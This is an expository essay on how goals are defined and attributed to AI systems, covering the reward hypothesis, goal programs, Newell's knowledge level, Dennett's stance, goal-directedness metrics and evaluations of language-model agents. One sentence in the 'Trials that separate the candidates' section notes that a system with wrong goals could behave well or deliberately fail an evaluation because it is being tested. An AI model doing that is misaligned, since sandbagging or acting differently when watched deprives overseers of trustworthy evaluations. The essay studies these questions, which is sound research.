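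In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) look for goals that reward can't express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must find a reward function that gets a learner, Bob, to do it. Alice's task is a specified goal, and the reward is how she conveys it. The paper deals with Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state).

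Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. To make this concrete, suppose that a robot goes back and forth between two doors. At each door it plays a recording of either "hello" or "welcome", and its owner wants a different greeting at each door but doesn't mind which goes where. The state records only which door the robot is at. Let a and b be the rewards for "hello" and "welcome" at the first door, and c and d the rewards for the same greetings at the second. One visit to each door then gives these totals:

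| First door | Second door | Total reward | Acceptable to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello | hello | a + δc | no |
| hello | welcome | a + δd | yes |
| welcome | hello | b + δc | yes |
| welcome | welcome | b + δd | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + δc + δd, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both of the others, the sum of their totals would be higher too, so no choice of a, b, c and d works. Further visits multiply all four totals by the same factor, so they don't help.

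The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid is less contrived and has the same problem. Any direction will do, and the state is the robot's position. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small test settings, and in nearly every setting no Markov reward could express some of those sets. They also found tasks that reward can express in each of several environments separately, but that no single reward function can express in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know exactly which environment Bob will operate in.

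The greeting task is easily fixed by including the last greeting in the state. A reward of 1 whenever the new greeting differs from the last one then specifies what the owner wants. Bowling and colleagues mention that a follow-up paper by Abel's group resolves the original counterexample in much the same way. So the example is evidence against rewards that ignore history, but much weaker evidence against scoring behaviour with a number.

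### What the reward hypothesis requires

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals fit. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They prove that a Markov reward with a suitable discount matches these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
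2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when one mixes the same chance of C into both.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount, a number from 0 to 1.

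John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the first four famous as axioms of rational choice. These four are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth makes a Markov reward possible, and the greeting task violates it. Saying "welcome" at the second door is better if the first greeting was "hello", but worse if it was "welcome". The first greeting can therefore reverse the preference, which multiplying by a number from 0 to 1 can't do.

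Some ordinary goals break the other conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can conflict with independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximise its earnings while keeping its average delay to at most ten minutes. Route A earns £20 with a ten-minute delay, route B earns £30 with a twelve-minute delay, and route C earns £10 with an eight-minute delay. Between A and B, the firm has to choose A, because B breaks the limit. But suppose the firm must choose between tossing a coin to pick A or C and tossing a coin to pick B or C. The first option averages £15 and nine minutes, and the second averages £20 and ten minutes. Both respect the limit, so the firm prefers the second, which earns more.

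Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, if the hypothesis is true, reward functions can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Justice and mercy are a standard example of values that may have no common measure. The parcel robot's nine unranked pairs look like the same problem, but Wellman and Doyle would disagree, because they assume that the goals describe only part of a complete set of preferences.

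Keeping several rewards separate, instead of adding them into one total, gives a designer more freedom. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which would include the greeting task. Bowling and colleagues answer that using this extra freedom always violates at least one of the five conditions.

They decline to call the hypothesis true or false. It is supposed to cover everything we mean by goals, and it looks too strong for that, because managers ask for rules like the taxi firm's all the time. Someone who thinks that any coherent goal must meet the five conditions can still say that the firm has stated its goal badly.

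### The goals people invent

Researchers made up most of the goals in these arguments, but Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked members of the public to invent some. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom containing objects such as balls and blocks, then invented a single-player game to play there, with rules for scoring. According to the preprint of the same title (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), 114 of the 192 people the team contacted finished the experiment, taking about 44 minutes on average. The researchers kept 98 games after excluding those that were unclear, duplicated or against the rules.

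They translated each game by hand into a small programming language they adapted from one that planning researchers use to state goals. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. It must include the conditions to look for and a scoring rule, and it can also include a setup and an ending condition.

In one game, the player gets a point each time they throw a ball against a wall and then catch or touch it. No one could tell the score from the state of the room at the end. In another, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. That game combines one thing to achieve with two conditions to maintain along the way.

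The programs contained 126 different structures, ignoring which objects filled them. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, and exactly half appeared only once. People seem to build goals mostly out of a few familiar parts and then add something unusual.

The team also wrote a program that generates new games. It learned to tell the real games from scrambled versions of them, then altered and recombined games and kept the ones that scored as most human-like. A separate group of 100 people rated real and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games of the same broad type as a real game did not differ significantly from real ones on any of seven measures, including fun and human-likeness. Generated games of types that no participant had invented were rated about 1.4 points less human-like than real ones on a five-point scale. The raters didn't agree with one another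 very well, so the lack of a significant difference in the first comparison is only modest evidence that those games were as good as the real ones.

The study shows that people easily come up with goals about a whole course of events, and that programs can capture many of these goals. It is much weaker evidence that all human goals have this form. The instructions required a scoring system, and the researchers left out games that needed too much interpretation, so goals that are hard to score were unlikely to appear. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. Even when a goal translates well into a program, that doesn't show that the participant had anything like a program in mind.

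### What a system can do with each kind of goal

A system with a set of final states can test whether it has finished. A system with only a cumulative reward can't determine whether to keep looking for something better, because a total of 8.1 doesn't show whether 10 was possible. But the reward lets it compare two imperfect results, which a plain goal test can't do.

How much a system can do also depends on where the description of the goal is. If the reward function is in the system's memory, the system can score an action before taking it, and the function might count as an encoded goal. If the system only receives a number after each step, it has to act before it gets a score, and the condition that the number stands for may not be stored anywhere in the system.

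If a goal is stored in memory as a program, the system can also change its parts. It can replace the ball with a block, or add "without leaving the rug", to make a new goal and immediately score attempts at it. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise reducing every goal to a reward function. They think this serves neither people who want to give goals to machines nor agents that set their own goals.

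Programs also help infer someone else's goal. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals that people had invented for a game of launching a ball at obstacles. For each goal, a computer scored every combination of 100 launch strengths and 360 angles, and estimated how likely a player with that goal would be to take each shot. Given a player's actual shots, it then picked the goal that made them most likely. It did better than chance when choosing among two to eight goals, though the researchers describe it as far from perfect.

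None of these formats shows whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues prove their theorem for an agent that can work out the reward from its own observations, then adapt it, under the same five conditions, to a designer who supplies rewards that reflect the designer's preferences. Likewise, the program for "throw the ball into the bin" could describe a game a participant made up, a researcher's instruction, or the output of a generator that doesn't play games.

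In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) gives that name to objectives defined by features of the agent instead of an external task. His main example is expected prediction error, or how wrong the agent expects its predictions to be. Such an objective is about the agent, but a programmer could still have specified it.

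## Is a goal a fact about the system or an observer's description?

People often ascribe goals to machines they have never looked inside, and the predictions they make on that basis are often right. Newell offered an explanation in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), a lecture he gave as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He had helped build GPS more than twenty years earlier.

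### The knowledge level

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels: as a circuit with voltages, as logic gates that handle bits, and as a program that handles symbols. Each level has its own parts and laws, so a programmer doesn't need to know much about circuits. Newell proposed another level above the program, called the *knowledge level*. At this level the system is an agent, which consists of a body that can act, knowledge and goals. He defines a goal as "a body of knowledge of a state of affairs in the environment". It differs from the agent's other knowledge only in that the agent strives to bring that state about.

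Under the *principle of rationality*, the law of this level, an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. When several actions lead to the same goal, all of them remain candidates. When the agent has two goals, it prefers actions that serve both. Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and an agent wants B covered and A off the table. Moving A or C onto B would serve the first goal, and moving A onto B or C would serve the second. Only moving A onto B serves both, so the principle predicts that move.

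To predict what an agent will do, an observer ascribes knowledge K and goals G to it, looks at its surroundings, and works out what a rational agent with K and G would do there. The observer needs no theory of how the agent works inside and can just imagine being in its position, with those goals, and reason as usual. According to Newell, the agent actually has a symbol system that lets it act as if it had K and G.

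The method often fails. Newell calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete", meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may not be describable at that level. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king catches his daughter's lover and makes him choose between two identical doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a lady whom he will marry. The princess finds out which is which, and also that the lady is her chief rival in looks. She nods towards one door, her lover goes straight to it, and the story ends without revealing what was behind it.

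The princess wants her lover alive and doesn't want her rival to have him, and no nod she could give would achieve both. Even a complete list of her knowledge and goals wouldn't predict her choice. Newell thinks this reflects a real dilemma for her, not a flaw in the theory. Her choice could be calculated by adding numbers for how much she wants each outcome, but he regards that as giving up, because a full set of preferences over every outcome already specifies the choices. He wanted to derive them from what the agent knows about how to reach its goals.

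### Ascribed by an observer, yet internal

Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. Goals are a kind of knowledge, so by this definition a goal is something an observer ascribes. Yet he also writes that an agent's goals "certainly are internal to the agent", and that computer system levels are "not just a point of view".

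Newell defends the second claim by arguing that such levels aren't optional ways of looking at things. Anyone can ignore any object's appearance and consider only its mass, but an electronic circuit can be described as a system of logic gates only if it behaves like one, and most circuits don't. Having a logic level is therefore a fact about a circuit. Newell thinks that having a knowledge level is a fact in the same sense, and he offers this as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be "dead wrong".

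This argument supports a weaker claim than Newell's remark that goals are internal. If "it wants A on B" reliably predicts what the arm does, that is a fact about the arm. But other hypotheses may predict the same behaviour, because the observer has to fill in both the knowledge and the goals. When the arm puts A on B, one observer can say that its goal is "A on B" and it knows which block is which, while another can say that its goal is "A on C" and it mistakes B for C. Newell says that observers can infer goals from behaviour because goals are fairly stable. That helps, but they still have to assume something about what the agent knows.

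Newell's readers have defended the reality of the knowledge level in different ways. Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, considered the objection that observers can interpret the same system differently, with no standard for choosing between their interpretations. He replied that robustness is the test of whether something is real, and that states of knowledge are potentially as robust as any states in science. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, read Newell as a pragmatist who ties a concept's reality to its practical effects, so that the reality of the knowledge level depends on context. On this reading, the arm's goal would be real in the settings where ascribing it works, which is a weaker claim than that the goal is inside the arm.

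### Dennett's stance and McCarthy's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had developed a similar idea, the *intentional stance*. In the procedure Young and West quote from him, the observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing exactly the same class of systems, but that they differed because Dennett's levels belong to the observer who adopts the stance.

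Dennett held that if attributing beliefs and goals to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail, then the system really has them, because there is nothing more to having them. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does well to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and hardly anyone could predict its moves by tracing its circuits. Dennett also held that the pattern these attributions pick out is objective, and that somebody who predicted every move from physics alone would still miss it.

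John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied this way of talking to a thermostat. In his 1979 essay *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and its goal is for the room to be all right. McCarthy knew that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat. But he distinguished between an ascription that is useful and one that is merely legitimate, which requires only that it express the same information about a machine as it would about a person. He thought the simplest case was a good place to see what ascribing a belief or goal involves.

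An obvious objection is that this view gives goals to too many things. If a thermostat wants a comfortable room, perhaps a stone wants to stay where it is. Dennett considered the claim that a lectern wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world, and answered that it adds nothing to our predictions, since we could already predict that the lectern would stay put. Thermostats are harder to exclude because they respond to their surroundings. Dennett accepted that there is no sharp line between things that have goals and things that don't. As someone gives a thermostat more senses and more ways to act, fewer and fewer descriptions fit it, and at some point talk of its beliefs stops seeming like a joke.

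A critic can accept all this and still object that the standard is too low. If a thermostat meets it as well as a person does, people must mean something else when they ask whether a machine *really* has a goal.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The formula measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random.

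The supposition has to yield predictions for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For every level of average utility that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent beyond its success. This gives a family of policies, and the score uses the one that best predicts the behaviour:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

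MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function and Π_U is the family of policies. The sum runs over the decisions D, Pa_D is whatever directly influences a decision, such as what the agent sees, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. (The paper writes π^maxent where this formula has π′.)

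In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policy in the family that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.6. A random guess gives each direction 50%. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 ≈ 0.28 bits

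A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are 0.19 and 0.69.) The score drops quickly as the mouse gets less reliable, to about 0.03 bits at 60%.

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28. The authors accept this, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

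The formula settles part of the argument about how easily goals can be attributed. A stone has only one option, so no prediction of it can beat a random guess, and it scores 0. If the thermostat chooses between "on" and "off" and always chooses correctly, it scores 1 bit, which is more than the 80% mouse. The formula adds up the decisions, so a hundred such choices score 100 bits. The score measures the amount of evidence that the system pursues the goal, and a simple device can provide a lot of it.

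The score can also be made meaningless, because for any predictable system one can write a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does. By that function, the system is perfectly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining the utility function only over variables other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. But someone still has to choose those variables, and a system strongly directed at something the observer didn't think to include can get a misleadingly low score.

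### Absent cheese and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their first counterexample, the mouse may still be looking for cheese, but there is none to find. Its behavior can't affect whether it gets any, so a random walk is as good as the best search. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because every agent would count as directed at anything beyond its influence.

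The formula doesn't quite support this. When every policy has the same utility, the most random one predicts behaviour no better than chance, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote but add that 0 is then also the highest possible score. This is a fair objection, because a mouse that searches every corner scores the same as one that is asleep. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent, a warning their paper includes. An observer who wants to know the mouse's goal therefore has good reason to add cheese, so that some policies have higher utility than others.

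In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, the score is again 0. But if the observer also records the route, a mouse that always goes left scores a full bit for the goal of reaching the black hole from the left. Whether the mouse looks goal-directed therefore depends on what the observer chose to record, which supports Rajcic and Søgaard better than the missing-cheese example does.

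The paper also considers two mice that can both smell the cheese and that each choose a direction in response to the other's choice. The diagram of causes now contains a loop, which the framework behind the score doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways around this, but they require assumptions about whether the mice compete, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer could treat the second mouse as part of the environment and score only the first. That should work while the second mouse has fixed habits, but probably not when the mice are really competing.

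### How finely to describe the goal

The objection that Rajcic and Søgaard press hardest is about how precisely an observer can identify a goal. A mouse going for a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, only the protein, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. In general, if one goal is a list of conditions and another is the same list with one condition added, how can an observer tell which one the agent is pursuing?

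One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. Their agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They enlarged the target from one square to four, each time scoring a policy that was optimal for that target. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. They also had a program search for the utility function with the highest score, and that score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it behaved like an agent whose goal was to reach only those, and the search gave that narrower goal a higher score than the one the policy was optimal for.

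It is similarly hard to tell means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect one variable only through another, the agent's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. An agent that works towards next week's state of affairs therefore scores at least as high for tomorrow's, and the score alone doesn't establish that tomorrow's matters only as a means to next week's.

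### Trials that separate the candidates

The obvious reply is to run more trials, as when starting the arm with C on B told "A on B" from "B covered". The original move, A from the table onto B, also fits a third goal, "A off the table". Assuming that the arm always makes as few moves as possible, each goal predicts something different from a new starting position:

| Start | "A on B" | "B covered" | "A off the table" |
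|---|---|---|---|
| A on C, with B beside them | A onto B | A onto B | no move |
| C on B, with A beside them | C to the table, then A onto B | no move | A onto C |

The first trial can't distinguish "A on B" from "B covered", but the second distinguishes all three. If the arm responds to the second trial by moving C to the table and A onto B, the new starting position must not satisfy its goal, since the arm would otherwise have stayed put. That leaves 1,024 of the original 2,048 possible goals. An observer who also relies on the assumption about the number of moves can rule out the two other arrangements that were one move away, leaving 256.

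An observer could find out which of the 13 arrangements satisfy the arm's goal by starting the arm once from each and noting when it does nothing. This assumes that the arm never makes a mistake, that its goal doesn't change, and that it stops once the goal is met. Even then, the trials can't distinguish between two descriptions that fit the same arrangements. If B is the red block, "A on the red block" fits all 13 trials as well as "A on B". The observer can repaint the blocks and try again, but only after realising that colour might matter.

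Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a more general result of this kind. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments, everything in them is visible, and the agent maximises its utility perfectly in every one. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that differences between the agent's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what an observer can infer. An arm that mistakes B for C is a small example of such a difference.

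Their own trials used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which was given a maze as text and had to reach a marked square one step at a time. The team reflected and rotated the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes how hard a maze is. The model did about equally well each time, with no statistically significant differences. This is decent evidence against rival explanations, such as a tendency to move right.

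In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the marked square, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that didn't follow a best route, 75% went towards the key. A goal of reaching the marked square doesn't explain these detours, and a model with the goal of collecting keys would have picked up the key in the other 83% of runs too. There may be no simple goal that fits this system exactly.

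Another problem is that an agent may behave differently because it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could still behave well, or deliberately fail an evaluation, if that served its purposes.

### Unwilling or unable

A system that misses its goal may be incapable of reaching it, or it may not be trying very hard, and a score based on success alone mixes the two up. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities towards a given goal, and they measure it as

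GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

E[R_π] is how well the model does on average, E[R_π₀] is how well random actions do on average, and the maximum is the best that any policy with the model's capabilities could do. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model manages 16.5 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

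To find out what a model is capable of, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. For the tower task, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block using a measuring action whose results were noisy, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes the same errors but always stacks the two blocks it takes to be tallest. There were four main tasks, each with three to five blocks:

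- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: work out the same division and build it, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear as a distraction.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

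The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the first and last tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall is uncertain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but did not. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered its score.

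The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not only about the tasks. Encouragement made a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the first task when its instructions included "really go for it" and worse when they said that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

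This is progress on the question of effort, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method could in theory handle cases like the stone. (Strictly, a stone has no score, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0.) But Everitt and colleagues start from the goal specified in the prompt and measure how fully the model pursues it, without looking for other goals. They mention that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, in which case a model that stops measuring early might be diligently pursuing a different goal. The method also assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high.

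All eight models have since been superseded, and the team couldn't test reasoning models systematically because those models often made up the environment's replies. We can therefore learn little about current systems from the results.

### Looking inside the system

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining the system itself can identify the right goal when its behaviour fits several. Two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. And they argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese.

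They tested the first of these doubts by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't directly encode goals.

One failed detector is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. It is doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all. A goal would also be hard to find in the raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues recovered the rough location of the marked square from their model's internal activity. It would presumably be easy to tell the two kinds of network apart by testing which task's points each one sorts correctly.

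Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework an observer uses to study it. They are right that the observer chooses which variables to record and which goals to consider. But two observers who make the same choices will get the same score for the 80% mouse, so the score is not a matter of opinion. A person's height isn't a matter of opinion either, even though someone has to choose between inches and centimetres. This argument is weaker when several goals fit equally well, because nothing in the score then makes one of them *the* goal.

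Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as rough tools in suitable settings. They propose putting agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence, without attributing goals or intentions to them. This would certainly show more than a mouse in a corridor does, but it is less clear that the observer could avoid attributing goals. An agent that keeps going back to a locked door is persistent if it is trying to get in, but not if it is patrolling the corridor.

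## Can a system pursue a goal that only its designer represents?

An observer can ascribe a goal to a machine without knowing whether the machine contains a description of that goal. Some machines certainly contain no such description, and people have disagreed since the 1940s about whether these machines can still pursue a goal.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argue that a system can pursue a goal that only its designer represents. They call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime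 attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

A designer's purpose doesn't make a machine purposeful in this sense. People design clocks to tell the time, but a clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it uses *negative feedback*, meaning its remaining error controls what it does next. Suppose a torpedo points 40° away from a ship and turns back by half the remaining angle at each step. The error falls to 20°, then 10°, then 5°. If each turn is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 60° on the other side, then 90° on the first side, then 135° on the other. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare these growing swings to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

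They also allow purposeful behaviour without feedback along the way. A snake sees a frog, then strikes too quickly to correct its aim. Their other example is a machine that somebody has set to hit a glowing object, although the machine can't detect light. The person who aimed it saw the light, but no signal from the target reaches the machine. This fits badly with their claim that attaining a goal requires some signals from the goal, unless it is enough for the signals to reach the designer.

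### Looking for something that isn't there

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised this account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted, for instance, that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object".

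Taylor and the philosopher Israel Scheffler both raised a more serious objection, which is that a goal's object may be missing. Someone can search a drawer for matches when there are none in it, or spend years looking for the fountain of youth. A missing object can't send signals, so signals from the target can't explain the search.

Scheffler raised a related problem about a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that the crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. Without a caught mouse to point to, an observer has only the crouching as evidence of the cat's goal.

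One reply is that the cat *would have* chased a mouse if one had appeared, and would have kept chasing it around obstacles. This seems right about the cat, but Tugby finds that the obvious ways to turn it into a general definition either have counterexamples or become empty. The reply also can't cover every search, because a program can look for the largest prime number, which couldn't turn up in any possible circumstances.

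Powers (1978) suggests a better reply in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*. He argues that a control system can be organised only around the effects on its own inputs, because these contain everything about the outside world that can matter to it. Consider a robot that drives around until its light sensor gives a high enough reading. In a dark room, no lamp sends it a signal, but the sensor still gives a low reading, and the gap between that reading and the required one explains why the robot keeps moving.

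This reply works for simple devices, but it requires the machine to contain the reading it is meant to reach. If that reading is a setting someone can change, as with a thermostat's dial, it looks rather like an encoded goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left an object's internal structure out of their method, so they couldn't use this reply without giving up part of their approach.

### Goals for the compiler only

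In the 1980s, researchers at SRI International, where STRIPS had been developed, found a way to write explicit goals for a robot without putting them into the robot. Kaelbling's 1988 paper *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* described a language called Gapps, in which the programmer writes a top-level goal and a set of *goal-reduction rules* that replace goals with more specific ones. A compiler translates the goal and rules into the description of a circuit, and the robot runs that circuit.

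Gapps has three basic kinds of goal: do an action, achieve a condition, or maintain a condition. One of Kaelbling's rules covers getting to a place p. If the robot isn't facing p, the rule reduces the goal to facing p, and otherwise to having moved towards p. Suppose the top-level goal is to be at Stan's office, and two further rules reduce "face p" to turning and "move towards p" to driving forwards. The compiler then works as follows:

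1. It matches "be at Stan's office" with the rule for being at p, and puts Stan's office in place of p.
2. The rule contains an "if", so the compiler creates two branches, one for when the robot is facing the office and one for when it isn't.
3. Each branch still contains a goal to achieve, so the compiler looks for rules that match those goals. It finds "turn" for one and "drive forwards" for the other.
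4. No goals remain to reduce, and the compiler returns two pairs: *not facing Stan's office → turn* and *facing Stan's office → drive forwards*.

(A usable version also has to stop the robot at the door. Kaelbling's rule passes along a distance tolerance, presumably for this purpose.)

The circuit tests the conditions many times a second and outputs the action paired with one that is true. It can detect whether the robot is facing Stan's office, but nothing in it describes being at the office, because only the compiler used the goal expression.

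Kaelbling and her colleague Stanley Rosenschein also had a theory of what the signals in such a circuit mean, called *situated automata theory*. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), they say that a part x of the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every state of the world in which x has its present value. So if a wire is on only when it is raining, then while it is on it carries the information that it is raining. The machine does not need to contain the sentence about rain that its designer uses to describe this.

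They define goals in the same way. Let N, for "Nirvana", be a fixed top-level goal. Then x has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies N:

G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

where K means "carries the information that". Suppose N is that the robot's owner gets lunch, and a wire is on only when opening the right-hand drawer is sure to lead to that. While the wire is on, it has the goal that the drawer is open. No part of the machine has to mention drawers or lunch. (The definition also makes any impossible condition a goal, since an impossible condition implies everything. Kaelbling and Rosenschein concede this in a footnote and set such goals aside.)

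Under their definition, the machine therefore gains and loses goals as its signals change. But they write that a goal the designer builds in permanently is "nothing more than a specification", and that attributing it to the agent is "somewhat superfluous", though doing so may help the designer think.

### A table and a planner

The blocks world is small enough to show what happens when the goal stays with the designer. Ten of the 13 arrangements don't have A on B. This table gives a move for each of them, with towers listed from bottom to top:

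| Arrangement | Move |
|---|---|
| All three on the table | A onto B |
| A on C, B beside them | A onto B |
| B on C, A beside them | A onto B |
| C on B, A beside them | C to the table |
| C on A, B beside them | C to the table |
| Tower A, B, C | C to the table |
| B on A, C beside them | B to the table |
| Tower A, C, B | B to the table |
| Tower C, A, B | B to the table |
| Tower B, C, A | A to the table |

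In the other three arrangements, A is already on B and the arm does nothing. From any start, the arm gets A onto B in at most three moves, and no plan is quicker. For example, from a tower with A at the bottom and C on top, it takes off C, then B, then puts A onto B.

Suppose the user wants B on A instead. Someone replaces on(A, B) with on(B, A) in the planner, and the same search produces the new plans. In the table, nine of the 13 entries have to change. The arm must now do nothing in three arrangements where it used to move, move in three where it used to do nothing, and put B onto A in three where it used to put A onto B. The other four entries, such as taking C off A, stay the same because those moves help with both goals.

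If someone swapped the labels "A" and "B" everywhere in the arm's camera and motor connections, the old lookup table would put B on A. This works only because the new goal is the old one with the two names exchanged. No relabelling would make the arm put all three blocks on the table and leave them there.

A shorter program shows the same thing more clearly. The ten moves in the table all follow from these instructions:

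- If A is on B, do nothing.
- Otherwise, if nothing is on A or B, put A onto B.
- Otherwise, move the top block of the tallest tower to the table.

The rest of the program doesn't use the condition in the first line to determine what to do, even though that line looks like a goal test. Suppose someone changes it to "if B is on A, do nothing" and leaves the other lines alone. Starting with all three blocks on the table, the arm puts A onto B. B still isn't on A, and B is now covered, so the third line applies and the arm takes A off again. The arm repeats these two moves until someone switches it off. The designer had worked out what the arm should do in advance and written it into the second and third lines.

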